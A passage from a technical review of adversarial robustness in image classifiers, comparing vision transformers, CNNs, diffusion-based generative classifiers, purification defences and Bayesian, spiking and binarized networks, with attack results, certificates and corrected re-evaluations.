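| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Plain transformers have a large lead at a budget of 0.001, but that is only about a quarter of a grey level in an ordinary 256-level image file, so saving the altered image in that format would usually round the change away. At 0.005, about 1.3 grey levels, only the transformer trained with SAM keeps more than 1% accuracy.

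Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. It raised ViT-B/16 from 39.8% to 59.8%, although the SAM-trained version had no extra training data. The gain is slightly larger than the gap between the ordinary ViT-B/16 and the best convolutional network in the table. Swin-S and T2T-ViT-14 also use attention but did worse than VGG16, so attention alone does not produce the lead. Shao and colleagues suggest that local processing helps these two models learn fine detail, which improves clean accuracy but is easy to attack.

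The plain transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images, which might have explained their lead. Shao and colleagues therefore included two convolutional networks pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images. These scored only 6.5% and 8.1% at 0.001, so more data alone does not make a network robust.

They also compared certificates from randomized smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, removes the noise with a separate network, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the leading class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the answer is safe, with high probability, against L2 changes up to

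R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.32. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet-50. Much of this gap probably comes from the noise removal, which worked less well for the ResNet. Before any certification, accuracy on the denoised images was about 65% for the transformer and 48% for the ResNet.

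In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern with PGD. At a budget of 0.3 grey levels, ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 misclassified about 63% of images, while ResNet-50 misclassified 86%. At one grey level, all three misclassified more than 96%.

At 0.1 grey levels, the larger Mixer-L/16 was still harder to attack than ResNet-50, although its total error rate was higher (41% compared with 36%). These totals include images that the models misclassify without an attack, which are 20% for the Mixer and 7% for ResNet-50. The attack itself added about 21 percentage points for the Mixer and 29 for ResNet-50.

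Benz and colleagues also used a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label. It needed an average L2 change of 3.98 to fool ViT-B/16 and 1.74 to fool ResNet-50. A white-box attack found much smaller changes, averaging 0.47 and 0.37 respectively. The black-box attack therefore made much larger changes than necessary, especially on the transformer, which exaggerated the transformer's advantage in robustness.

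MLP-Mixer is especially vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that an attacker adds to every image. With a budget of 10/255, Benz and colleagues found perturbations that fooled both Mixers on about 99% of images, compared with 85% to 94% for the transformers and convolutional networks. Perturbations made for other architectures also fooled the Mixers on 95% to 96% of images. Benz and colleagues had no clear explanation for this weakness, but the success rate barely depended on which architecture a perturbation was made for, so the Mixers may fail under almost any strong repeated pattern.

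The transformers' lead disappears at standard budgets. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) tested transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are ResNets first trained on a very large dataset. The L-infinity budgets were 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. Every model's accuracy fell to 0.0% under one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error.

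A single-step attack would have made these models look much more robust. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method left a Big Transfer model with 85.2% accuracy and the best transformer with 56.3%, while PGD reduced them to 0.0% and 1.2%. These results are compatible with those of Shao and colleagues, because the ImageNet perturbation budget here is 62 times their smallest.

### Comparing similar models

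The models in the early comparisons differed in more than architecture. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) also concluded in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* that transformers are more robust. But their plain transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while their convolutional networks were trained only on ordinary ImageNet. The plain transformers also had 49 to 304 million parameters, compared with about 25 million for two of the three convolutional networks.

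Bai and colleagues compared more closely matched models, and the transformer led by only 4.3 percentage points at a budget of 0.001. They used DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and a ResNet-50 with about 25 million, both trained for 100 passes through the same ImageNet images. However, the optimizers differed, and only DeiT-S was trained with strong data augmentation, which alters or combines training images, so even this small lead may not come from the architecture.

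Results for DeiT-S also suggest that training matters a great deal. At the same budget, Shao and colleagues measured 43.1% for a version that had also learned from a convolutional network's predictions, about twice the 22.1% that Bai and colleagues measured for their version.

Bai and colleagues obtained a clearer result with an attack that pastes four textured patches onto an image, covering up to 10% of it. With the usual training for each model, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, which replaces a rectangle in one training image with part of another, raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1%, and adding random image distortions raised it to 52.4%. The original gap came from the training images, since the transformer's usual training already included CutMix, which made it more robust to foreign patches.

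On shifted data, where the images differ from the training set but nobody has attacked them, the transformer remained ahead. Bai and colleagues searched for the training method that helped ResNet-50 most and compared three test sets:

| Test | ResNet-50, usual training | ResNet-50, best training | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, difficult natural photographs (accuracy) | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
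| Stylized-ImageNet, altered textures (accuracy) | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| ImageNet-C, noise, blur and similar faults (error score, lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |

A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S's predictions scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. This suggests that DeiT-S's advantage comes mainly from its architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) confirmed that DeiT-S does better on shifted data, even compared with ResNets that use a more modern type of convolution. Handling unusual images well is therefore a different ability from resisting attacks.

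### Shift invariance and the margin

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, argue that shift invariance, one of convolution's main strengths, is also a cause of vulnerability. In their simplest example, one class contains only an image of a white dot on a grey background, and the other contains only an image of a black dot in the same place. If grey is 0, white is +1 and black is −1, the images are 2 apart in L2, and a linear classifier that uses only the dot's value has its boundary at distance 1 from each.

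Now suppose that the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot is, and that pixels shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. A linear classifier can then use only the sum of all the pixels, because unequal weights would favour some positions. For an image with d pixels, the best weights of length 1 are all 1/√d, so the white-dot image scores 1/√d and the black-dot image −1/√d. The margin shrinks from 2 to 2/√d. In a 28×28 image, an attacker can bring the white-dot image to the boundary by darkening every pixel by 1/784, an L2 change of only 0.036. The altered image still looks like a white dot on grey.

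Singla and colleagues extend this to neural networks. They use the neural tangent kernel to prove that, at infinite width, a two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions learns this same fragile boundary, while a fully connected network learns the robust one. Real networks of finite width behaved as predicted.

However, a shift-invariant classifier can still be robust on this data. A white dot and a black dot in different places are √2 apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores every shifted copy would be shift invariant and would withstand any L2 change smaller than about 0.71. The weakness comes from combining shift invariance with a linear boundary. Training produces this boundary even though a better one exists, so in the terms used earlier, the fault is in the model and its fitting.

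On MNIST, Singla and colleagues varied a network's shift invariance by changing only the padding around the image. Without padding, the network was fully connected, and its prediction stayed the same after a random shift 18% of the time. With full padding, this rose to 98%. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD.

The comparison with transformers is weaker evidence. Two transformers gave the same prediction after a shift 78% and 84% of the time, compared with 87% and 88% for two Big Transfer models. The transformers were more robust, but the difference in shift invariance is small, and the four models differ in many other ways. In the comparisons on harder datasets, the less shift-invariant networks also tended to have lower clean accuracy.

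Experiments on other artificial data show that shift invariance can either reduce or improve robustness. When each class consisted of 50 mutually orthogonal random patterns, the average L2 change needed to fool the network was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a convolutional one. When the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, the figures were 0.129 and 0.272, so the convolutional network was more robust. Shifting a random pattern produces new patterns that can bring the classes closer together, but shifting a wave produces only a combination of waves already in its class.

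Benz and colleagues tried a similar test with two images, one of a vertical black stripe and one of a horizontal black stripe. Fooling the convolutional network took an average L2 change of 12.6, compared with 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the transformer. The changes that fooled the convolutional network contained stripes all over the image, as we would expect for a model that detects stripes everywhere, while those for the fully connected network had one stripe in the centre. Such a small test illustrates the mechanism but does not measure its importance in real networks.

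### Frequencies and reversed rankings

To test whether attacks use different frequencies against different architectures, Shao and colleagues split PGD perturbations into frequency bands and added back only the low or the high frequencies. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.01:

| Model | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
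| T2T-ViT-14 | 75.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 60.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

For the ResNet, the high frequencies did nearly as much damage as the full perturbation. For ViT-B/16 they did much less, although neither band alone came close to the full attack. PGD built these perturbations using every frequency, and an attacker restricted to low frequencies from the start could do more damage, so the low-frequency results do not show that these models resist low-frequency attacks.

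Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered whole images instead. They blurred ordinary and adversarial images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, then gradually restored the higher frequencies. With only low frequencies, convolutional networks classified both kinds of image about equally well. As more frequencies returned, their accuracy on the adversarial CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers' accuracy on the two kinds of image already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. Attacks on convolutional networks therefore work mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones.

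This would explain why smoothing and JPEG compression, which remove fine detail, did little to help the plain transformers that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested. Filtering is not a reliable defence for convolutional networks either. The 40% comes from attacks that were not designed for the filter, and an adaptive attacker could move the perturbation into frequencies that the filter does not remove.

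Attacks aimed at what transformers rely on can make them more vulnerable than convolutional networks. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests lie). Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, wrote attacks that change only the magnitudes, only the phases or only the pixels, while keeping the total L2 change small. Changing pixels worked best against ResNets, while changing phases worked best against ViT and Swin transformers. Under phase and magnitude attacks, the transformers were more vulnerable than the ResNets, except when the typical change was below about one grey level per pixel, which is also the range where the earlier studies found transformers more robust.

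The result also casts doubt on how well pixel attacks measure transformers' robustness. An attacker who can change pixels freely can produce any image that a phase attack can. If the phase attack succeeds more often for the same L2 change, the pixel attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Some of the transformers' apparent robustness to pixel attacks was therefore due to the weakness of those attacks.

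A further test by Kim and colleagues, which combined the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another, supports the importance of phase. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these mixtures to the class of the image that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. Training also matters, since DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet after learning from a convolutional network's predictions. A version trained without this step was, like the other transformers, most vulnerable to phase attacks.

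Fu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, also designed an attack on single patches to exploit the way attention spreads information from one patch to the others. Such changes are usually visible, so they belong to a different threat model from changes limited by a small L-infinity budget. The transformer at first withstood Bai and colleagues' textured patches better than the convolutional network did, so which architecture is more robust to patch attacks depends on the attack and the training.

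The frequency results suggest a compromise between the two families of explanation for adversarial examples. The same images contain fragile patterns at many frequencies, and a model's architecture and training influence which patterns it uses. This would also fit the finding that adversarial examples transfer poorly between convolutional networks and transformers.

### After adversarial training

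Comparisons at standard budgets are informative only after adversarial training, because without it the accuracy of both architectures falls to almost zero. Bai and colleagues trained both on ImageNet against changes of up to 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget.

| Model | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
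| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

With ReLU, its usual activation function, ResNet-50 was about nine percentage points behind the transformer. Switching to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is common in transformers, closed the gap completely. Bai and colleagues attribute this to ReLU's abrupt change of slope at zero, which weakens adversarial training. The data and the convolutions stayed the same, so the activation function, which does not define either architecture, explains the whole difference in this test.

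Each architecture needs a training method that suits it, so giving both models exactly the same training would not have been fairer. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's usual optimizer, and became unstable with strong augmentation. DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a short PGD attack when trained with its normal augmentation, but about 44% when the augmentation started weak and grew stronger over the first ten epochs. When DeiT-S was trained with the ResNet's method, its clean accuracy fell to 59.9%. A comparison can therefore favour whichever architecture the researchers tuned more carefully.

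Other results after adversarial training are mixed. Aldahdooh and colleagues quote an early version of the paper by Shao and colleagues, which reported that transformers had no higher robust accuracy than large convolutional networks such as WideResNet-34-10, possibly because the transformers need more data or longer training. But Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which the robustness of adversarially trained transformers generalized better than that of convolutional networks.

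The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) concludes that transformers remain as vulnerable to attack as convolutional networks but fail in different ways. It also credits adversarial training for the 59.8% that Shao and colleagues measured, but that model was trained with SAM, which perturbs the weights, not the images.

Theory suggests one reason adversarial training might make the architectures more alike. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. In each input, one patch contains a signal μ that identifies the class, and the others contain noise. The attacker can change every patch by up to τ in L2 distance. If τ is much smaller than the signal length ‖μ‖, attention learns to focus on the informative patch. When τ is moderate,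 the attacks cancel this learning, so the attention weights stay almost equal and the transformer behaves like a linear model that averages the patches.

Even then, the model can be robust if the signal is strong enough. With enough training data, the proved upper bound on its error under attack is

exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where C is a constant, d is the number of features in a patch and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. When τ is half the length of the signal, the exponent is a quarter of its value without an attack. If real transformers behave similarly, strong adversarial training may remove part of what distinguishes them from other models. The theorem does not cover deep transformers, however, or images in which many patches carry useful information.

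## Retested claims: generative and Bayesian classifiers

Most of the classifiers compared so far learn directly which class to assign to an input. A generative classifier instead learns what the inputs of each class look like. For a new input x, each class's model gives a likelihood p(x | y), which measures how well class y accounts for x. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior P(y), the share of inputs that belong to the class:

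P(y | x) = p(x | y) P(y) / Σ p(x | y′) P(y′)

Suppose 80% of the images in a collection show cats and 20% show dogs. For one image, the cat model gives a likelihood of 0.001 and the dog model 0.006. Multiplying these by the priors, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.0008 and 0.0012. The probability that the image shows a dog is therefore 0.0012/(0.0008 + 0.0012), or 60%.

Researchers expected generative classifiers to resist small changes because each class's model has to account for the whole image, whereas an ordinary network can rely on any pattern that separates the classes, however faint. In a good generative model, a faint change should barely affect the likelihoods, and a strange pattern should lower them for every class.

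However, the decision depends only on the difference between the classes' log-likelihoods, which can be small even when the log-likelihoods themselves run into the thousands. If an image's log-likelihood is −6,000 for dogs and −6,005 for cats, and both classes are equally common, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%, although the two numbers differ by less than 0.1%. A generative classifier can even be linear. Modeling each class as its average image plus equal Gaussian noise in every pixel gives the nearest-centroid classifier, which is linear. Any robustness therefore has to come from the quality of the class models.

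### Early results on digits and photographs

Schott and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with a model they called analysis by synthesis. It uses variational autoencoders, networks that generate images from short codes, to estimate how well each class accounts for a digit. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, write that it was more robust than discriminative models, and that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's results supported this finding. According to Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers were robust on MNIST and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, such classifiers had a clean accuracy below 50%.

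Fetaya and colleagues attributed such failures to the training objective. Maximizing likelihood rewards a model for describing images well, and the class label contributes very little to that description. A label with ten equally likely values carries 3.3 bits of information, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits. A model can therefore describe images almost perfectly while making little use of the label. Adding a classification term to the objective improves accuracy but makes the generated images worse.

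Later generative classifiers were accurate on CIFAR-10 but still vulnerable to attack. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked two of them with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A classifier by Zimmermann and colleagues, which applies Bayes' rule to likelihoods from a model closely related to diffusion models, fell from 95.04% accuracy on clean images to 0.00% under attack. JEM, which models images and labels jointly, fell from 92.90% to 8.20%.

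Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches by feeding an image and its features from an ordinary convolutional network into a generative classifier. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept over 80% accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 0.05 and about 50% at 0.1. The test was mild, since the usual L2 budget is 0.5. The classifier also samples some of its variables at random, which can weaken a gradient attack.

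### Classifying by denoising error

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To turn one into a classifier, Chen and colleagues add known noise to the input and ask the model to predict that noise, once for each class label. The right label should help the model, so the class with the smallest prediction error wins. If x_t is the image at noise level t, ε the added noise and w_t a weight for each level, the probability of class y is proportional to

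exp(−average of w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²)

where ε_θ is the model's prediction. If the average weighted error is 40 with the label "cat" and 42 with "dog", and there are no other classes, the probability of "cat" is 88%. Apart from a constant, the negative error is a lower bound on the logarithm of the likelihood. The wrong class can therefore win if the bound is looser for the right one.

Their full method, the robust diffusion classifier, first cleans the image. In five steps, it changes each pixel by up to 8/255 in total, so that the diffusion model, without any label, can denoise the image more accurately. These are the results for 512 CIFAR-10 images:

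| Method | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Cleaning, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Cleaning, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Network adversarially trained for L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Network adversarially trained for L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

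The full method beat the L-infinity-trained network by 4.77 percentage points under the L-infinity attack, or about 24 images. Most of its robustness to this attack seems to come from the cleaning step, since an ordinary network with the same cleaning reached 71.68%. Chen and colleagues say this step can be seen as a form of purification, in which a defender cleans an input before classifying it.

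The diffusion classifier without cleaning is more informative about generative classification. It had no adversarial training, yet it kept 35.94% accuracy at a perturbation budget where ordinary networks fall to almost zero. This figure is more trustworthy than those for the methods with cleaning, because AutoAttack can use the classifier's gradients directly and they vary little from run to run. But one result suggests that some attacks may not work on it. Under an attack that slightly bends the image, its accuracy was 93.55%, the same as on clean images, while the adversarially trained networks scored 3% to 5%.

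Chen and colleagues also calculated how an ideal diffusion model would classify images. It would choose the class whose stored examples are closest to the input on a weighted average, much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. It had 100% robust accuracy in their test, which they take as support for the generative approach. But they define the ideal model as one that fits both the training set and the test set. Every test image therefore has a labelled copy of itself among the stored examples, so the result is weak evidence of robustness on new images.

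### Long computations and random steps

The cleaning makes the full method hard to attack, because an exact gradient has to pass through every cleaning step, and each step already contains a gradient of the diffusion model. Chen and colleagues had enough memory to do this for only one step. For the five-step version, they approximated the gradient by treating the cleaning as if it left the image unchanged. With one step, accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate attack, so they concluded that the approximation was good enough. But it could get worse with more steps, and they could not check this.

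The cleaning is also random, because each step uses one randomly chosen noise level instead of an average over all levels. Chen and colleagues introduced this to save time and found that it greatly improved robustness, which they attribute partly to the extra randomness. Since randomness can also mask gradients, the 75.67% could reflect a weak attack. An attack given the random choices in advance would be a better test.

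### Certificates for diffusion classifiers

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first derived a certificate from a limit on how fast the diffusion classifier's output can change as its input changes. With this certificate, the certified L2 radius can never exceed 0.39, and it averaged 0.156.

Chen and colleagues got much better results from randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Most classifiers do badly on noisy images, but the researchers adapted the diffusion classifier to score such images directly. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, it had 91.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 82.2% at an L2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75, without adversarial training or extra data. An earlier smoothing method, which denoises each copy and passes it to an ordinary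 classifier, certified 76.6% at 0.25 with extra data.

These certificates hold with high probability and cover only small L-infinity changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.5 includes every L-infinity change of up to about 2.3/255, well below the usual 8/255. The certificates still show that a generative classifier can be fairly accurate and provably robust to small changes without adversarial training. As with adversarially trained networks, this does not refute the data-level explanation, because the smoothed classifier is less accurate on clean images (91.2%) than the fragile generative classifier (95.04%).

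Certifying one image takes up to 100 million runs of the network, because the network must process 10,000 noisy copies at up to 1,000 noise levels for each of ten class labels. Chen and colleagues give a figure of a billion. *ADBM* (2024) estimates that even without certificates, the robust diffusion classifier needs several hundred times as much computation as the paper's own purification method.

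Most of this computation grows with the number of classes, which is a serious problem for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Chen, Inouye and Gao therefore use a model that generates images from coarse to fine and can calculate a likelihood in one pass. On 100 ImageNet classes, it needed 89 times less computation than a diffusion classifier and was less than one percentage point less accurate. But its likelihoods were not smooth. Noise that barely changed an image's appearance altered 69% of the codes that represent it, so the researchers had to average over several noisy versions. They did not find the robustness to unusual images that others had reported for diffusion classifiers.

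### Purification

In purification, a generative model cleans the input and an ordinary classifier then labels it. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues found that some of the adversarial perturbation remained after the cleaning and made the classifier mislabel the image, but that attacks did not make the diffusion model produce an image of another class.

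Testing DiffPure also takes a lot of compute. Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, report that it uses 14.26 trillion operations per image, against 1.12 billion for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, describe how estimates of its robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 have fallen. The original DiffPure paper reported 70.64%, two later evaluations found about 46%, and a third, which controlled the randomness, found 16.8%.

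Liu and Wei explain why averaging the gradient over many random runs, the usual way to handle randomness, is not enough. The averaged attack targets the system's typical behaviour, but the altered image passes through only one run. The noise in DiffPure affects the cleaned image about 170 times as much as small changes to the input do, so an attack that works on average may fail in that run. The averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on a given run. When Liu and Wei used the same noise for the attack and the test, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5% at 4/255.

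The lower figures assume that the attacker can predict the noise, which a defender could keep secret. But if the attacker may submit the same image repeatedly, one favourable draw of the noise is enough for the attack to succeed. The remaining 23.7% does not depend on chance. With the noise fixed, the diffusion model shrinks the neighbourhood around an image to about a quarter of its radius, which makes the attacker's change smaller before the image reaches the classifier. Cleaning did not restore the original images, since it increased the average L2 distance between them and the attacked images from 1.08 to 3.64.

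Adversarial training still gives the best results on the standard leaderboard, RobustBench. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that the leaderboard excludes defences that depend on randomness or optimization at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them. RobustBench therefore does not rank purification or the robust diffusion classifier. The leading entries do use diffusion models to generate extra training images.

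Training a small classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model takes less compute. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) reports 56% accuracy under AutoAttack for one such classifier on CIFAR-10. The same classifier scored 44% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks and 37% under a simpler attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 37%. Huang and colleagues found that similar classifiers withstood small changes better than ordinary networks but needed adversarial training to be competitive.

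### Averaging over many networks

Bayesian neural networks take a different approach. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the training data to get a posterior distribution. The classifier draws S sets of weights w₁, …, w_S from the posterior and averages their predictions:

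P(y | x) ≈ (1/S) Σ P(y | x, wₛ)

Disagreement between the networks is a measure of uncertainty. If one network gives class A a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5, the same as if both gave it 0.5. In the first case, the uncertainty comes from the model, because the data are not enough to determine which network is right. In the second, both networks' predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous.

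No one can calculate the posterior of a neural network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior if it runs long enough, but it is practical only for networks with a few hundred thousand weights. Some methods that need less computation fit a simpler distribution, for example by treating every weight as independent. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random neurons at test time.

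### Two arguments for inherent robustness

Gal and Smith (2018) argued that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples, in the sense of inputs that it confidently misclassifies. Their argument has two main premises:

- The training data cover everything that belongs to a class, apart from variations that the network's design already ignores, such as a shift in position.
- The network is confident only near the training data, and its uncertainty rises everywhere else.

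A confident answer then means the input is close to a training example of the right class. An attacker can still push an image into an uncertain region, but the user can reject uncertain answers.

Carbone and colleagues (2020) argued instead that the gradients of the sampled networks cancel out. They assume that:

- the inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the pixel space;
- the training data are unlimited and the network is wide enough to fit them, so all the sampled networks agree on the surface and have no slope in the loss along it;
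- the data say nothing about slopes perpendicular to the surface, so upward and downward slopes are equally likely.

If these assumptions hold, the average gradient at every point on the surface is zero. Suppose the second of two features is always 0 in the data and each network computes the score x₁ + w·x₂, so the data do not constrain w. A single network with w = 100 mislabels the input (1, 0) if x₂ decreases by slightly more than 0.01. But if w and −w are equally likely, the average score is x₁, and changing x₂ has no effect on it.

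This argument covers only attacks that follow gradients, and even PGD often starts from a random point near the image, where the theorem does not apply.

### Corrected attacks on Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues reported experiments on MNIST that seemed to confirm their theory. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code, corrected the errors and repeated the attacks:

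| Network | Clean accuracy, retested | Single-step attack, reported | Retested | PGD, reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Independent weights | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

In the original figures, PGD did slightly less damage than a single-step attack, which was already a warning sign. The code mistakenly applied the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, this turns a prediction of 100% into 23% and makes the loss much flatter. The code also averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of attacking the averaged prediction. For many images, very large scores caused numerical errors that made the gradient exactly zero.

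Feng and colleagues found similar mistakes in other papers. Zhang and colleagues attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average. Another paper by Smith and Gal reported that uncertainty could reveal adversarial images of cats and dogs, but its code applied the softmax twice and cropped the noisy comparison images incorrectly. After corrections, the detector did no better than chance.

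They then trained their own networks, using small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10, and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD. Each pair in this table gives the clean accuracy followed by the accuracy under attack.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3%, 0.6% | 92.3%, 6.7% | too costly |
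| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4%, 0.5% | 93.0%, 5.4% | 94.1%, 4.2% |
| Independent weights | 99.2%, 0.6% | 92.6%, 5.5% | 94.8%, 5.3% |
| Distribution over functions | 99.3%, 0.6% | 92.6%, 5.5% | 93.5%, 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3%, 1.1% | 92.3%, 8.0% | 93.5%, 4.7% |

Averaging brought no clear benefit at these or smaller budgets. The sampled networks probably share weaknesses, as we would expect if the fragility comes from the data or from the form of the network. We cannot separate these causes with this experiment, because all the models are neural networks trained on the same images.

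Carbone and colleagues' argument assumes unlimited data and width, and this assumption is the most likely to fail. Feng and colleagues accept the theory in that limit but do not test its assumptions one by one. After the corrections, however, PGD had useful gradients to follow, so the gradients had not cancelled. This was true even with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so crude approximations to the posterior cannot be the only reason. Real networks learn from limited data and may still have slopes along the surface, and averaging a limited number of them leaves some slope perpendicular to it. In the two-feature example, if w is typically about 100 in size, the average of 100 networks still has a typical slope of 10, and a change of about 0.1 in x₂ reverses the decision.

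The evidence on Gal and Smith's argument is more direct. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over many rejection rates. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Against an attack that also lowered the uncertainty, the three less computationally demanding methods scored between 17.5% and 27.3% on MNIST. These networks were more confident about attacked images than about clean ones, so the premise that uncertainty rises away from the training data fails, at least in the directions that an attacker chooses. Earlier attacks on Gaussian processes had exposed a similar weakness.

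Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, reaching 60.2% on MNIST, which is above chance, but only 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. A closer approximation to the posterior may therefore make the uncertainty more useful, which would be consistent with Gal and Smith's argument. Feng and colleagues' network had only about 100,000 weights. It is still unknown whether the same method would make larger networks more robust.

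## Retested claims: capsule, spiking and binarized networks

Bayesian networks looked robust partly because of mistakes in the attack code. With capsule, spiking and binarized networks, even a correctly coded attack can overstate robustness, because gradients can vanish or become unreliable. Researchers reported that all three resisted small input changes better than ordinary networks, but attacks adapted to each design later removed most of the difference. Some spiking networks kept a small advantage, but only at certain attack settings.

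### A step with no slope

Neurons in spiking and binarized networks have all-or-nothing outputs. Suppose a neuron fires if 2x₁ − x₂ is above 1, and the network classifies the input as "cat" if it fires and "dog" otherwise. For the input (0.7, 0.41), the sum is 0.99, so the classification is "dog". Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by 0.004 each brings the sum to 1.002, which changes the classification to "cat". But the output is flat on both sides of the threshold, as in a decision tree, so the gradient at the original input is 0 × (2, −1) = (0, 0). PGD therefore leaves the input unchanged and fails to find this adversarial example.

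Training by gradient descent would fail for the same reason. Developers therefore keep the step when the network computes its output, but replace its slope with an invented one, called a surrogate gradient, when they compute gradients. One common choice is a triangle centred on the threshold:

slope = max(0, γ − |v − V_th|) / γ²

where v is the sum, V_th the threshold and γ the triangle's width. With γ = 1, the slope at 0.99 is 0.99 and the gradient is (1.98, −0.99). PGD then raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which is the right attack.

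A triangle that is too narrow can still give a gradient of zero, as one of width 0.25 would if the sum were 0.6. A very wide triangle causes a different problem in a large network, because it gives weight to many neurons that no allowed change could switch.

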